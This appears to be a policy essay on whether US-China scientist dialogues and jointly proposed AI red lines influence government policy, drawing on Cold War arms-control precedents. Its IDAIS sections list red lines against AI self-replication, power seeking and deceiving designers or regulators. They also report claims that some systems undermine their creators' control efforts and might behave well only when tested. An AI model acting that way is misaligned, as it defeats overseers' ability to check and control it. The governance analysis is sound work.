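# Whether scientist dialogues and mutual red lines can influence US and Chinese AI policy

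## How scientists could influence a state, and how to tell whether they did

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, comes mainly from the United States and China. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) credits the two countries together with most of the world's progress in AI. That gives each government a stake in the other's rules. If only one observes a limit, the other can still build the forbidden system, and the harm from it may cross borders. But the two countries are rivals, and officials in both treat a lead in AI as a matter of national security.

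Since 2023, senior scientists from China and the West have met to discuss these dangers, chiefly in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They have issued short consensus statements that the participants in a meeting draft together and sign in their own names. Some contain red lines. A red line is a limit on what AI systems may do, or on what people may use them for, that its proposers say no one may ever cross. One example is that no AI system should copy itself without human approval. Governments can draw red lines too. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The presidents were describing their own conduct, whereas scientists who sign a red line are asking others to observe it.

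### Track 1, track 1.5 and track 2

Diplomats classify talks between countries by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments. In track 1.5 talks, as the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) uses the term, officials take part unofficially alongside private experts. Track 2 talks include no serving officials, and participants usually know their government's position but don't have to defend it. IDAIS is a track 2 dialogue, although most participants in track 2 talks on AI are foreign-policy and military professionals rather than scientists, according to China-US Focus.

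Talks that leave out officials have less authority but give participants more freedom. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast, two former US officials discussed the track 2 dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings has run with Tsinghua University in Beijing for seven years. One of them, R. David Edelman, argued that such talks let experts explore where policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability". He added that officials lack the time for long dialogues and studies of their own. The other, Ryan Hass, said he had met scepticism about track 2 both inside and outside government. Both men take part in the dialogue they were defending, but Edelman claimed only that track 2 can at best contribute better ideas, and he said it never has more access than track 1.

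Some dialogues do not aim to influence policy. Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar (2023), in *Track 2 Dialogues*, distinguish outcome-focused dialogues, which produce proposals for official negotiators, from relationship-focused ones, which build trust and understanding. They cite a survey of more than 100 dialogue projects, of which over 30 percent were outcome-focused and more than half were relationship-focused. A relationship-focused dialogue can achieve its aims without affecting policy for years.

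### Four routes from a meeting to a policy

Specialists in dialogue call the spread of ideas from participants to everyone else "transfer". The most direct route is through a scientist who attends a meeting abroad and also sits on a government committee at home, where they can brief a minister or draft a document.

Scientists could also influence a state by agreeing on shared wording, because officials who need a sentence on an unfamiliar subject may borrow one that respected people in both countries have already accepted. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes one tool for this, a glossary with parallel American and Chinese definitions of AI terms in national security. A privately funded dialogue published it in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026.

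Trust and contacts take longer to influence a state. People who have argued with each other for years know whom to call when official talks begin. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a June 2026 analysis of the coming government dialogue, argues that China's leading AI safety scientists have no formal authority to negotiate but are the most likely source of the working-level expertise and trust that negotiators will need.

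Signatories also try to build public pressure by writing op-eds, giving speeches and talking to journalists. They hope voters or legislators will push a government that ignored the experts.

It is unclear how often any of this works. Fisher and colleagues call some of the evidence on dialogue "dubious" and find no evidence on certain points. Their review covers conflicts between identity groups, such as Israelis and Palestinians, so it is a weak guide to talks among computer scientists.

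### Epistemic communities

The best-known theory of expert influence on states comes from the political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. His term is "epistemic community": a network of people whom others recognise as experts in some field, and whose knowledge of it carries authority with policymakers. Its members share four things:

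- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problems in their field
- standards for judging evidence
- a common policy project

A profession may share standards and a project. The shared values and causal beliefs are what set an epistemic community apart.

Officials facing a technical problem may not know what their country's interest is, especially when success depends on what other states do. They ask experts, and the answer shapes what they want. If the experts also gain posts in ministries and international secretariats, their influence can outlast the original problem. Haas expected experts to have more influence where officials regulate something for the first time and hold no strong prior views. That describes frontier AI fairly well, or at least it did in 2023.

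He also wrote that the distribution of power between states limits what experts can achieve. One study in his volume, on economic planning after the Second World War, found that experts could agree only in areas away from the main political fights. In commodity trade, experts agreed that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the attempt at coordination collapsed. Two decades later, Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that the concept had barely developed and that most research looked at groups of scientists in single cases. Researchers cannot learn from a single case what governments do when no such group exists.

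AI scientists only partly fit the definition of an epistemic community. Sheehan (2024) points out in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that they disagree about whether powerful AI could threaten humanity, and how soon. At a Shanghai conference in July 2024, Wen Gao, who directs a major Chinese AI laboratory, described human-level general AI as a distant possibility, while Andrew Yao, China's most eminent computer scientist, called for research to shift urgently towards safety. The signatories of a given statement may well form an epistemic community, but the field as a whole does not, so an official who dislikes the signatories' advice can find other experts.

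### Access to government in Beijing and Washington

According to Sheehan, academics in China fill the government's advisory bodies and ministries consult them on policy, while business leaders have less appetite or ability to shape public debate than in the United States, where technology executives often dominate it. The membership of the AI advisory committee that China's science ministry set up in 2017 is consistent with this comparison. Of its 27 members, 17 belonged to the two national academies of science and engineering and five came from industry, according to CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Gao and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar, both had seats. As of 2024, Gao was the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's leadership body. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Xue as an important outside adviser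 to the State Council, China's cabinet. China's foreign ministry, which has little technical capacity of its own, relies on the institute Xue founded.

President Trump named 13 people to the American counterpart, his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, in March 2026. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, counted one university scientist among them. Nearly all the others were current or former chief executives of technology companies. The White House said in March that it would add members, up to a maximum of 24. In Trump's first term, eight of the council's 15 members were university scientists. Riddle (2026), in *The U.S. relied on these science advisers*, reported that the administration has also dismissed hundreds of volunteer expert advisers across the government. A professor who signs a statement abroad therefore has a plausible way to reach a ministry in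 Beijing, but in Washington would probably do better to persuade a company, a newspaper or a member of Congress.

Access to government does not make Chinese scientists powerful. CSET found press reports of only one event after the 2017 launch that the whole committee attended. The Asia Society analysis describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both capitals, where few people have both the skill to test frontier models and the authority to make decisions. China's foreign ministry may listen closely to Xue, but it lacks the rank to direct the agencies that run AI policy. It is also unclear which way influence flows, because an adviser close to the government may bring the scientists' views to Beijing or the government's views to the scientists.

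### Levels of effect

"Influence" can mean anything from a borrowed phrase to a cancelled weapon, so it helps to separate four levels.

1. Official wording: a speech, declaration or policy document adopts a new idea or phrase.
2. An institution or channel: a government creates or backs a body, a regular dialogue or a line of communication.
3. A binding rule: a law, regulation or order obliges somebody to do something.
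4. Changed conduct: companies, laboratories or armed forces act differently from how they would otherwise have acted.

The Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks, which China, the United States and 27 other parties signed in 2023, placed no new requirements on them, so it counts only as a change in wording. A channel can achieve little more than that if no agency has the staff and authority to follow up on what leaders endorse. A binding rule may address a different danger from the one scientists had in mind. China's early algorithm regulations required "safety/security evaluations", but Sheehan explains that their purpose was largely to stop politically sensitive content. Conduct can also change without any rule.

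### Four tests of cause

Haas called the research methods for showing expert influence "straightforward but painstaking". The researcher identifies the expert group's members and their beliefs, traces their activities, shows their effect on decision makers at particular moments, names the credible outcomes that their influence ruled out, and tests other explanations. It also helps to compare the case with the period before the experts became active and with countries where they were absent. For statements and red lines, this mostly means checking timing, wording, the people involved and rival explanations.

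One test of influence is whether officials acted after the scientists did or had already started. In September 2021 an expert committee of China's science ministry wrote that AI should always remain under human control. President Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative used almost the same words in October 2023. The phrase predates the first IDAIS meeting by two years, so it cannot have originated there.

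The wording test relies on distinctive matches, such as an odd term, a number or an unusual list, because common phrases prove little. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 US and Chinese government and company documents collected in April 2024. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk they tracked except privacy. With that much shared vocabulary, officials in the two countries can write similar sentences without having read a scientists' statement.

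Xue Lan chaired the committee that wrote the 2021 text, and two years later he co-wrote a paper on extreme AI risks with Western scientists. So experts probably helped put "human control" into Chinese policy, but they did so through a domestic committee, before the international meetings began.

A rival explanation is any other cause that would account for the same change. China had reasons to sign the Bletchley Declaration whether or not its leaders feared frontier AI. Its officials had repeatedly worried about being excluded from international rule-making, and signing kept China involved.

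An invented case shows how the tests work together. Scientists from two countries meet in March and declare that no AI system should shut down part of an electricity grid without human approval. In September, one country's energy ministry issues a rule with the same prohibition. One of the signatories sits on the ministry's advisory board. The scientists claim a success because the rule came after their statement, closely matches it, and the signatory was an obvious person to take the idea to the ministry.

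A historian then opens the ministry's files and finds that an automated controller had blacked out a city the previous November. In January the ministry circulated a draft rule that already contained the approval clause, which its author had copied from a grid operators' manual. The advisory board did not meet between March and September. The scientists' claim now fails every test, and the ministry would have issued the same rule without the March meeting.

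Suppose instead that the January draft covered only public utilities, the statement asked for private ones too, the signatory briefed the drafters in May, and the final rule covered both. The scientists would then deserve credit for the extension, but still not for the rule itself. Real cases may often be mixed like this, and government files are usually closed, particularly in Beijing, so any conclusion about influence tends to be a judgement of likelihood.

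### Why a red line may hold without a treaty

A state can have reasons to keep a red line even though no court enforces it. A red line needs only coordination, not collaboration. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) defines coordination as acknowledging a shared view and then pursuing it separately, and collaboration as working jointly.

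A small calculation shows what it depends on. Let *G* be what a government gains by crossing the line. With probability *p* the other side finds out, and the crossing then costs the government *L*. Crossing may also do the country some harm, *H*, whether or not anyone notices. Restraint pays as long as

*pL* + *H* > *G*.

*L* includes both reputation (other countries trust the offender less) and reciprocity (the rival stops holding back). A shared fear belongs in *H*, which makes it valuable because *H* does not depend on detection. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. As Bucknall and colleagues recount, both sides saw the benefit of avoiding accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. The Soviet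 Union also had its own reasons to want secure warheads. Edelman similarly describes today's AI talks as resting on mutual interest rather than trust, and gives the example of terrorists or criminals using AI for biological or cyber attacks, from which neither government gains much.

Vague language can make a red line fail by lowering *p*, since the two sides can argue indefinitely about whether anyone has crossed it. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so even the subject of an agreement can be unclear. Without verification, *p* falls further, and verification is hard to get. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, considers Beijing hesitant to offer the transparency that arms control needs, and suggests that Beijing may see proposed deals as covert containment. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can assess a system's safety without access to it, but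 people in Washington can easily take this as a request for American technology.

Competition raises *G*. If very powerful systems are close, Sheehan expects "immense" pressure to build them first, and a leading state may also refuse to cooperate because it fears its rival will gain more. If neither government ever wanted to do what a red line forbids, *G* can be close to zero, and both will comply fully without the red line having changed their behavior.

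## The Cold War precedent of scientists and arms control

When the IDAIS scientists met in Beijing in March 2024, they cited the Cold War as a precedent, since scientists and governments on both sides had worked together to avoid nuclear disaster. The precedent is real but easy to overstate, because in the best-documented cases at least one leader already wanted an agreement, and historians still disagree about how much the scientists added.

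### The Pugwash Conferences

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was much more powerful than its designers expected. Fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the exclusion zone, and one man died. The following year the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others published a manifesto urging scientists to meet and discuss the danger. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, did so in July 1957 at a steel magnate's estate in Pugwash, Canada.

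*The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) reports that the conferences had grown to 175 participants by 1962. A small committee chose whom to invite. Participants argued over papers in private for three to five days, then published a statement of their main findings and recommendations, much as IDAIS does. The committee also sent the proceedings to heads of state. The committee soon cut ties with the magnate Cyrus Eaton because the American public had come to see him as pro-Soviet.

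Participants supposedly attended Pugwash meetings as individuals, but governments took a close interest. The Soviet government decided which of its scientists could go and hoped, especially in the early years, to use the meetings for propaganda. China's government also controlled its delegation. American delegates at times kept in close touch with the White House, partly to look more credible to their foreign counterparts (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019, *Article Review Forum No. 852*). But in the early 1960s the State Department forbade some government advisers to pursue separate contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

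Reports reached governments in various ways. Solly Zuckerman, chief scientific adviser to Britain's Ministry of Defence, wrote one for the ministry in September 1961. One Soviet participant was a KGB agent who could have reported directly to the top leadership. These links made Pugwash a more useful channel, but they also make it harder to know when a delegate was giving a personal opinion. By 1967 Joseph Rotblat, who ran the organisation, was describing it as an unofficial channel for airing ideas before governments took them up.

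### Missile defence and the 1972 treaty

In the 1960s both superpowers were developing anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. American scientists came to believe that these defences would make both countries less safe, for two reasons. If one side built a shield, the other's cheapest response would be to build enough warheads to overwhelm it. A shield would also work better against the few missiles that survived a surprise attack than against a full salvo, so in a crisis each side would have a reason to fire first.

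Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits an American epistemic community, in Haas's sense, with a key role in creating the shared international understanding of nuclear arms control. Pugwash helped spread the idea abroad but did not originate it.

There is good evidence that American scientists persuaded their Soviet counterparts. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument. Later that year, after several informal meetings with American scientists, he was more sympathetic, according to two Americans who met him before and after. These informal meetings seem to have mattered more than the conferences, but they depended on contacts that the conferences had created. In 1957 Soviet and American scientists had almost no other way to discuss nuclear policy.

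It is much harder to show that the converts then persuaded their leaders. The fullest attempt is *Unarmed Forces* (1999), for which the political scientist Matthew Evangelista worked in the Moscow archives of the Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry. He found that Pugwash scientists had personal and institutional links to the small group that decided arms control policy. At a 1967 conference a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence while a Soviet military official argued against them, and political leaders noticed the disagreement. But there is very little direct evidence of scientists making the case to those leaders. One of Evangelista's most valuable documents is a 1972 report by Mikhail Millionshchikov, who headed the Soviet group, on Pugwash's first 15 years. Millionshchikov was trying to justify continued government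 support, so he had reason to claim credit.

Soviet leaders could also have heard the argument against missile defences from American officials. In June 1967 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, made it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected it. Five years later the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites, later reduced to one.

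Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study for people who fund conflict prevention, tests Evangelista's account claim by claim and judges two explanations about equally likely. The first is that Soviet technical advisers had all lost faith in missile defence, so leaders could trade it away without losing much, whatever they thought of the scientists' argument. The second is that some advisers were still optimistic, and leaders gave up the technology because scientists had convinced them it was dangerous. Rani concludes that the treaty was plausibly a "big win" for track 2. That seems somewhat generous, because even on the second explanation American officials may have done part of the persuading, which would put the chance that Pugwash was decisive below one half.

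The treaty also suited people who did not share the scientists' reasoning. Soviet leaders wanted an arms control success to improve relations with Washington. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that the treaty's supporters advanced disarmament, stability and competitive advantage at the same time. Kubbig (1998), using sources not systematically evaluated before, found that Pugwash was significant as a forum but had clear limitations.

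The treaty was a binding rule on the scale used here, and it remained in force until the United States withdrew in 2002. It may have changed conduct very little. It did not seriously disrupt either country's near-term plans, and the Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing rapidly after 1972. Its larger benefit was probably to make later negotiations easier.

### The seismic monitoring project of 1986

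A ban on underground nuclear tests failed in 1963 because Moscow would not accept the on-site inspections that Washington wanted. For the next two decades, American opponents of a ban could argue that the Soviet Union would cheat. *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018) describes poor monitoring as both a real source of distrust and a pretext for delay.

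Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, created the opening in August 1985 when he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. That October Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised him, told the American physicist Frank von Hippel that the Soviet Union would let foreigners put seismometers around its main test site in Kazakhstan. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was already proposing seismic stations in both countries. In May 1986 the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed an agreement to set up three stations around each country's main test site.

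The Politburo strongly opposed opening the Soviet site first. But von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues recall in *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race* (2025) that the Americans moved quickly and by July were taking measurements less than 200 kilometres from the site. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the first year's cost at $2.4 million. NRDC expected the permanent instruments, in boreholes 300 feet deep, to detect explosions on the site as small as a few tons. The treaty limit at the time was 150 kilotons, tens of thousands of times larger.

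The Reagan administration was less welcoming. It would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed Nevada stations only if they also watched an American test and a demonstration of the administration's preferred measuring device. On August 8 the House of Representatives voted to cut off funding for a year for all but the smallest tests, and the NRDC credited the project with winning over several moderate members. House and Senate negotiators then dropped the measure just before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Iceland. The United States continued testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987.

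The project changed Soviet conduct on secrecy almost at once, but it did not stop either side from testing. Von Hippel and colleagues link it to the 1992 law in which Congress set an end date for American tests, and link that law to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, though they were describing their own work and that of a friend who had just died. The Soviet Union had also collapsed by 1992, which removed much of the case for testing.

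It is easier to argue that disarmament advocates influenced Moscow. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, argues that they had considerable success changing Soviet policy on testing and strategic defence in the 1980s. After the political system opened up in 1989, they could campaign more freely but achieved less. In a centralised state, persuading one leader can be enough to change policy. Many observers still think such activists had a negligible effect and credit the Reagan administration alone with ending the Cold War.

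### American and Chinese nuclear scientists

The closest precedent for IDAIS began in 1988, when a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences started regular private talks with Chinese scientists, many of them from nuclear weapons institutes. The committee had already been meeting Velikhov's group since the early 1980s. From the mid-1990s, American and Chinese weapons laboratories also worked together on verification and on securing nuclear material. The laboratories' cooperation collapsed at the end of the decade amid American accusations of Chinese nuclear espionage, but the academy talks continued.

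Meanwhile, China changed its position on nuclear testing. It conducted its 45th test in July 1996, announced a moratorium, and signed the test ban treaty that September. The timing is consistent with Chinese scientists having learned the case for arms control from Americans and taken it home. Some of them advised China's negotiators in Geneva.

The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston examined whether such ideas had changed Chinese policy. In *Learning versus Adaptation*, a 1996 article in *The China Journal*, he distinguished learning, in which officials change their beliefs about security, from adaptation, in which they pursue the same aims by new means. He found more adaptation than learning. His 2008 book *Social States* returned to the test ban, drawing partly on interviews with Chinese specialists. The treaty constrained China more than the United States, which had carried out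 over 1,000 tests, and nobody paid China to sign. Johnston argued that the deciding factor was China's concern for its reputation, since it did not want to be blamed for blocking a treaty that most of the world supported.

If that is right, Chinese arms control experts had a modest role. They could tell leaders how isolated China would be and help draft a position it could accept, but they had not convinced the leadership that a test ban would make China safer. China had also just finished a series of tests, so signing meant giving up less than it would have a few years earlier. Governments also influenced the experts, since American diplomatic pressure over Chinese weapons exports had helped create a community of Chinese arms control specialists.

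Even so, the result has lasted. As of February 2025, only India, Pakistan and North Korea had tested nuclear weapons since 1996, according to von Hippel and colleagues. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, which is still not in force.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Pugwash set up a study group on biological weapons in 1964. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing such weapons, in 1972, but then expanded its own programme, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme.

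The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov championed the programme, urging Soviet leaders to apply the new techniques of genetic engineering to weapons. He was a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, as Millionshchikov had been and Velikhov would be. Scientists with access to leaders can use their influence to promote weapons as well as to limit them.

The convention had no inspection system. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. When anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons, found that explanation plausible after talking to Soviet doctors in the 1980s. Trust between scientists could not replace an investigation on the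 ground, and the explanation was proved false only after Meselson led a team to Sverdlovsk in the early 1990s.

### Conditions for success, and how AI compares

| Case | Receptive leaders | Trusted insiders | Measurable limit | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence, 1972 | Yes, on both sides | Yes | Number of sites and interceptors | Satellites |
| Seismic project, 1986 | Gorbachev, but not Reagan | Velikhov | Size of an explosion | Seismometers |
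| China and the test ban, 1996 | Partly, for the sake of reputation | Yes, with modest influence | No nuclear explosions | A global sensor network |
| Soviet biological weapons | No | Yes, but one promoted the weapons | Weak: the ban turned on purpose | None |

Some AI scientists are trusted insiders, more obviously in Beijing than in Washington. China's centralised system may also let a few of them have great influence, as Velikhov did. Leaders are more receptive on some issues than others. They are likely to be most receptive where they would give up little by accepting a limit, but that is also where it is hardest to show that scientists changed the decision.

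AI is closer to biology than to nuclear testing in how hard it is to measure and check. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground in other countries, whereas an AI system that copies itself or helps somebody design a pathogen may leave no trace outside a company's servers. Governments could measure the computing power used to train a model, since large data centres are hard to hide, but that is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Much AI research also serves both harmless and dangerous ends, which was the difficulty with biology.

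Some cooperation does not require verification. In a public speech in December 1962, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, discussed permissive action links, which are locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The United States did not need to verify that Soviet engineers used them, because each side had its own reasons to want them. The United States and China could similarly share methods for keeping an AI system under its operators' control, provided that those methods don't also help a rival build a more capable system.

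Pugwash opened a channel where almost none existed, whereas Chinese and American AI researchers already read each other's papers and attend the same conferences. They would therefore learn less about each other's technical views from a new dialogue, though they may still learn a good deal about policy. They also have less time than the Pugwash scientists did, because AI is changing quickly. The treaty of 1972 came eight years after the informal meetings of 1964, and eight years ago the best language models struggled to write a coherent page.

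## The International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2023 to 2026

AI scientists from China and the West met five times between October 2023 and April 2026. At each meeting, which lasted a few days, they signed a statement on how to prevent AI disasters. Four of them started the series: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Zhang is a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu.

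The dialogues were meant to influence governments from the start. FAR.AI, the non-profit that organised the first meeting, said in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) that the scientists aimed to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments, and prepare for cooperation against the worst outcomes, including human extinction. It is therefore fair to judge the series by its effect on policy, although that would be the wrong test for a dialogue meant only to build trust.

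### Organisers, money and guests

Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped to set up the first meeting and then founded the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series. The forum began as a project of FAR.AI and has since become an independent non-profit, as FAR.AI announced in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). It finds a local partner for each meeting. The Beijing Academy of AI was the partner in Beijing, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory was one of two in Shanghai. Both have state backing, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*

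Western donors have paid for much of the work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* records a $500,000 gift for the dialogues in 2024 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Good Ventures lists two grants to the Safe AI Forum, totaling $1,167,513, that the American funder Open Philanthropy recommended. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* shows another $450,000 for 2025 and 2026. These grants add up to about $2.1 million, which is less than the 1986 seismic project cost in its first year, even before adjusting for inflation.

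Most guests are computer scientists, but the organisers also invite policy experts, company staff and a few former officials. Four of the 19 people who signed at the first meeting came from Chinese institutions. In Beijing, 13 of 24 signatories came from Chinese institutions or companies, according to the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

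The participants draft each statement during the meeting and publish it in English and Chinese. In Beijing they agreed on the text on the first day and showed it to officials on the second. In Venice they spent the first half of the meeting drafting, then presented the result to policy experts, including former heads of state, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. People who must agree on a text within days will tend to leave out whatever divides them. The Oxford, Beijing and London statements contain nothing about American limits on selling advanced chips to China or either country's military use of AI.

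### Access on each side

The Chinese signatories are much closer to their government than the American ones are to theirs. Xue Lan, the State Council adviser, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, both signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Two of the Shanghai signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated institute. *Special Edition*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, describes CAICT as important in testing AI systems, advising on policy and setting standards. Its staff could take an idea from a dialogue directly into a draft standard.

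No serving US official signed at any of the first four meetings. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who signed at Oxford, had been a technology adviser in the Obama White House. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who signed in Venice, is a former justice of California's Supreme Court and heads the Carnegie Endowment. Some signatories had links to American AI companies, which may matter more in Washington. Samuel Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, and Dan Hendrycks, then an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, signed in Shanghai. Neither runs a company, while several of the Chinese signatories have been founders or chief executives.

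Strictly speaking, IDAIS has not always been a track 2 dialogue, because Singapore sent people who held government posts. The head of Singapore's AI safety institute signed the Beijing and Venice statements, and a senior official of its media and technology regulator also signed the Venice statement.

### From Oxford to Venice

The first group met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, and published its statement on the eve of the Bletchley summit. The signatories wrote that AI may pose "an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) sets out their recommendations in full. The scientists wanted governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require independent audits. They also recommended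 setting "clear red lines", which they did not specify, and immediately shutting down any system that crossed one, including all its copies.

They named five in Beijing in March 2024, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- **Autonomous replication or improvement:** AI systems should not be capable of copying or improving themselves unless humans explicitly approve and help.
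- **Power seeking:** no AI system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Assisting weapon development:** no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyberattacks:** AI systems should not be capable of carrying out, on their own, cyberattacks that do serious financial damage or comparable harm.
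- **Deception:** AI systems should not be capable of consistently misleading their designers or regulators about whether they are likely or able to cross the other four lines.

The limits on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid a system from having an ability, even if it never uses it. They are therefore stricter than a ban on the act, and regulators can test for the ability before a product's release. The drawback is that a general-purpose model may gain a dangerous ability along with useful ones, since a system that is good at finding software flaws can help repair or exploit them. Words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" also leave plenty of room for argument about whether a system has crossed a red line.

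The group wanted to require developers to show, through tests or mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross the red lines. The signatories also proposed that countries lose access to global markets if their AI rules failed an international audit. This was probably the most ambitious idea in any of the statements, because it would have let outsiders judge American and Chinese law.

In Venice in September 2024, the scientists turned to what governments would need to enforce such limits. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) repeated the phrase "global public good" from the Oxford text and made three proposals. The first was for emergency preparedness agreements, under which national AI safety authorities would meet and commit to registering models, reporting incidents, setting tripwires and preparing contingency plans. The second would require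 developers of models above a capability threshold to make a convincing case for their safety before release and to monitor them afterwards. The third was for research on verification, so that one state could check another's claims without having to trust it.

The largest weakness of the Beijing list was the lack of a way to verify compliance. The scientists called for tools that could detect violations, as seismometers detect nuclear tests, but nobody had built them yet. They wanted many governments and philanthropists to fund the research so that no single country would control it.

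### From Shanghai to London

At the Shanghai meeting of July 2025, the signatories wrote that some AI systems already showed the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the text, thought much of it echoed earlier statements but noted that it was more urgent, since the group had previously described such risks as mostly in the future.

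The Shanghai statement again called for developers to test their systems for safety. It also called for research on systems that are safe by design, and for red lines on AI systems' behaviour that an international body could verify. In Beijing, the scientists had mostly tried to rule out abilities instead. Limits on behaviour are easier for companies to accept because they allow more capable systems to be built, but a deceptive system might behave well during a test and badly later.

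The London meeting, at the Royal Society in April 2026, was mainly about people using AI to attack others. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) carries the full statement. The signatories predicted that, within a year, non-state actors with very few resources would have some cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. They listed hospitals, water supplies, power grids and financial markets as possible targets. They thought biological misuse was developing more slowly, though AI systems were already outperforming experts with doctorates on tasks relevant to designing pathogens. Loss of control over AI, the main subject in Shanghai nine months earlier, came up only briefly at the end.

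The group made a long list of requests, most of them more practical than those in the earlier statements:

- Governments and developers should agree on levels of hacking ability that trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay, under a "legal compact" rather than voluntary promises alone.
- Developers should give trusted defenders early access to models so that they can repair weaknesses, and should check the identity of people who use the most dangerous ones.
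- The leading AI countries should share warnings of AI-enabled cyber threats and build their own capacity to test models.
- Developers should research ways to remove dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and then adopt them.
- Governments should make it compulsory for suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen for dangerous sequences.

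In Beijing the scientists had said that no system should be able to carry out a seriously damaging cyberattack on its own. In London they accepted that some systems could already perform offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks, and they concentrated on who should get access and how soon. They expected some damage whatever governments did. This looks like a retreat from the original red line, though it may be the only sensible response once the ability exists.

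The requests in the London statement were probably the ones Washington and Beijing would find easiest to accept. The statement names both countries as having a particular responsibility to coordinate, but the threat it describes comes from terrorists, criminals and lone individuals, so neither government would have to limit its own hacking. In terms of the earlier calculation, the harm *H* is large for both sides and the gain *G* from refusing to cooperate is small. For the same reason, if the two governments do cooperate against such attacks, it will be hard to show that they needed scientists to suggest it.

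### Effects in China

The clearest effect of the dialogues so far is access to officials. The day after finishing the Beijing red lines, the group presented them to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). A New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Pioneers Call for Protections Against 'Catastrophic Risks'* also mentions the briefing. But FAR.AI did not name the officials, and their enthusiasm may have been only politeness.

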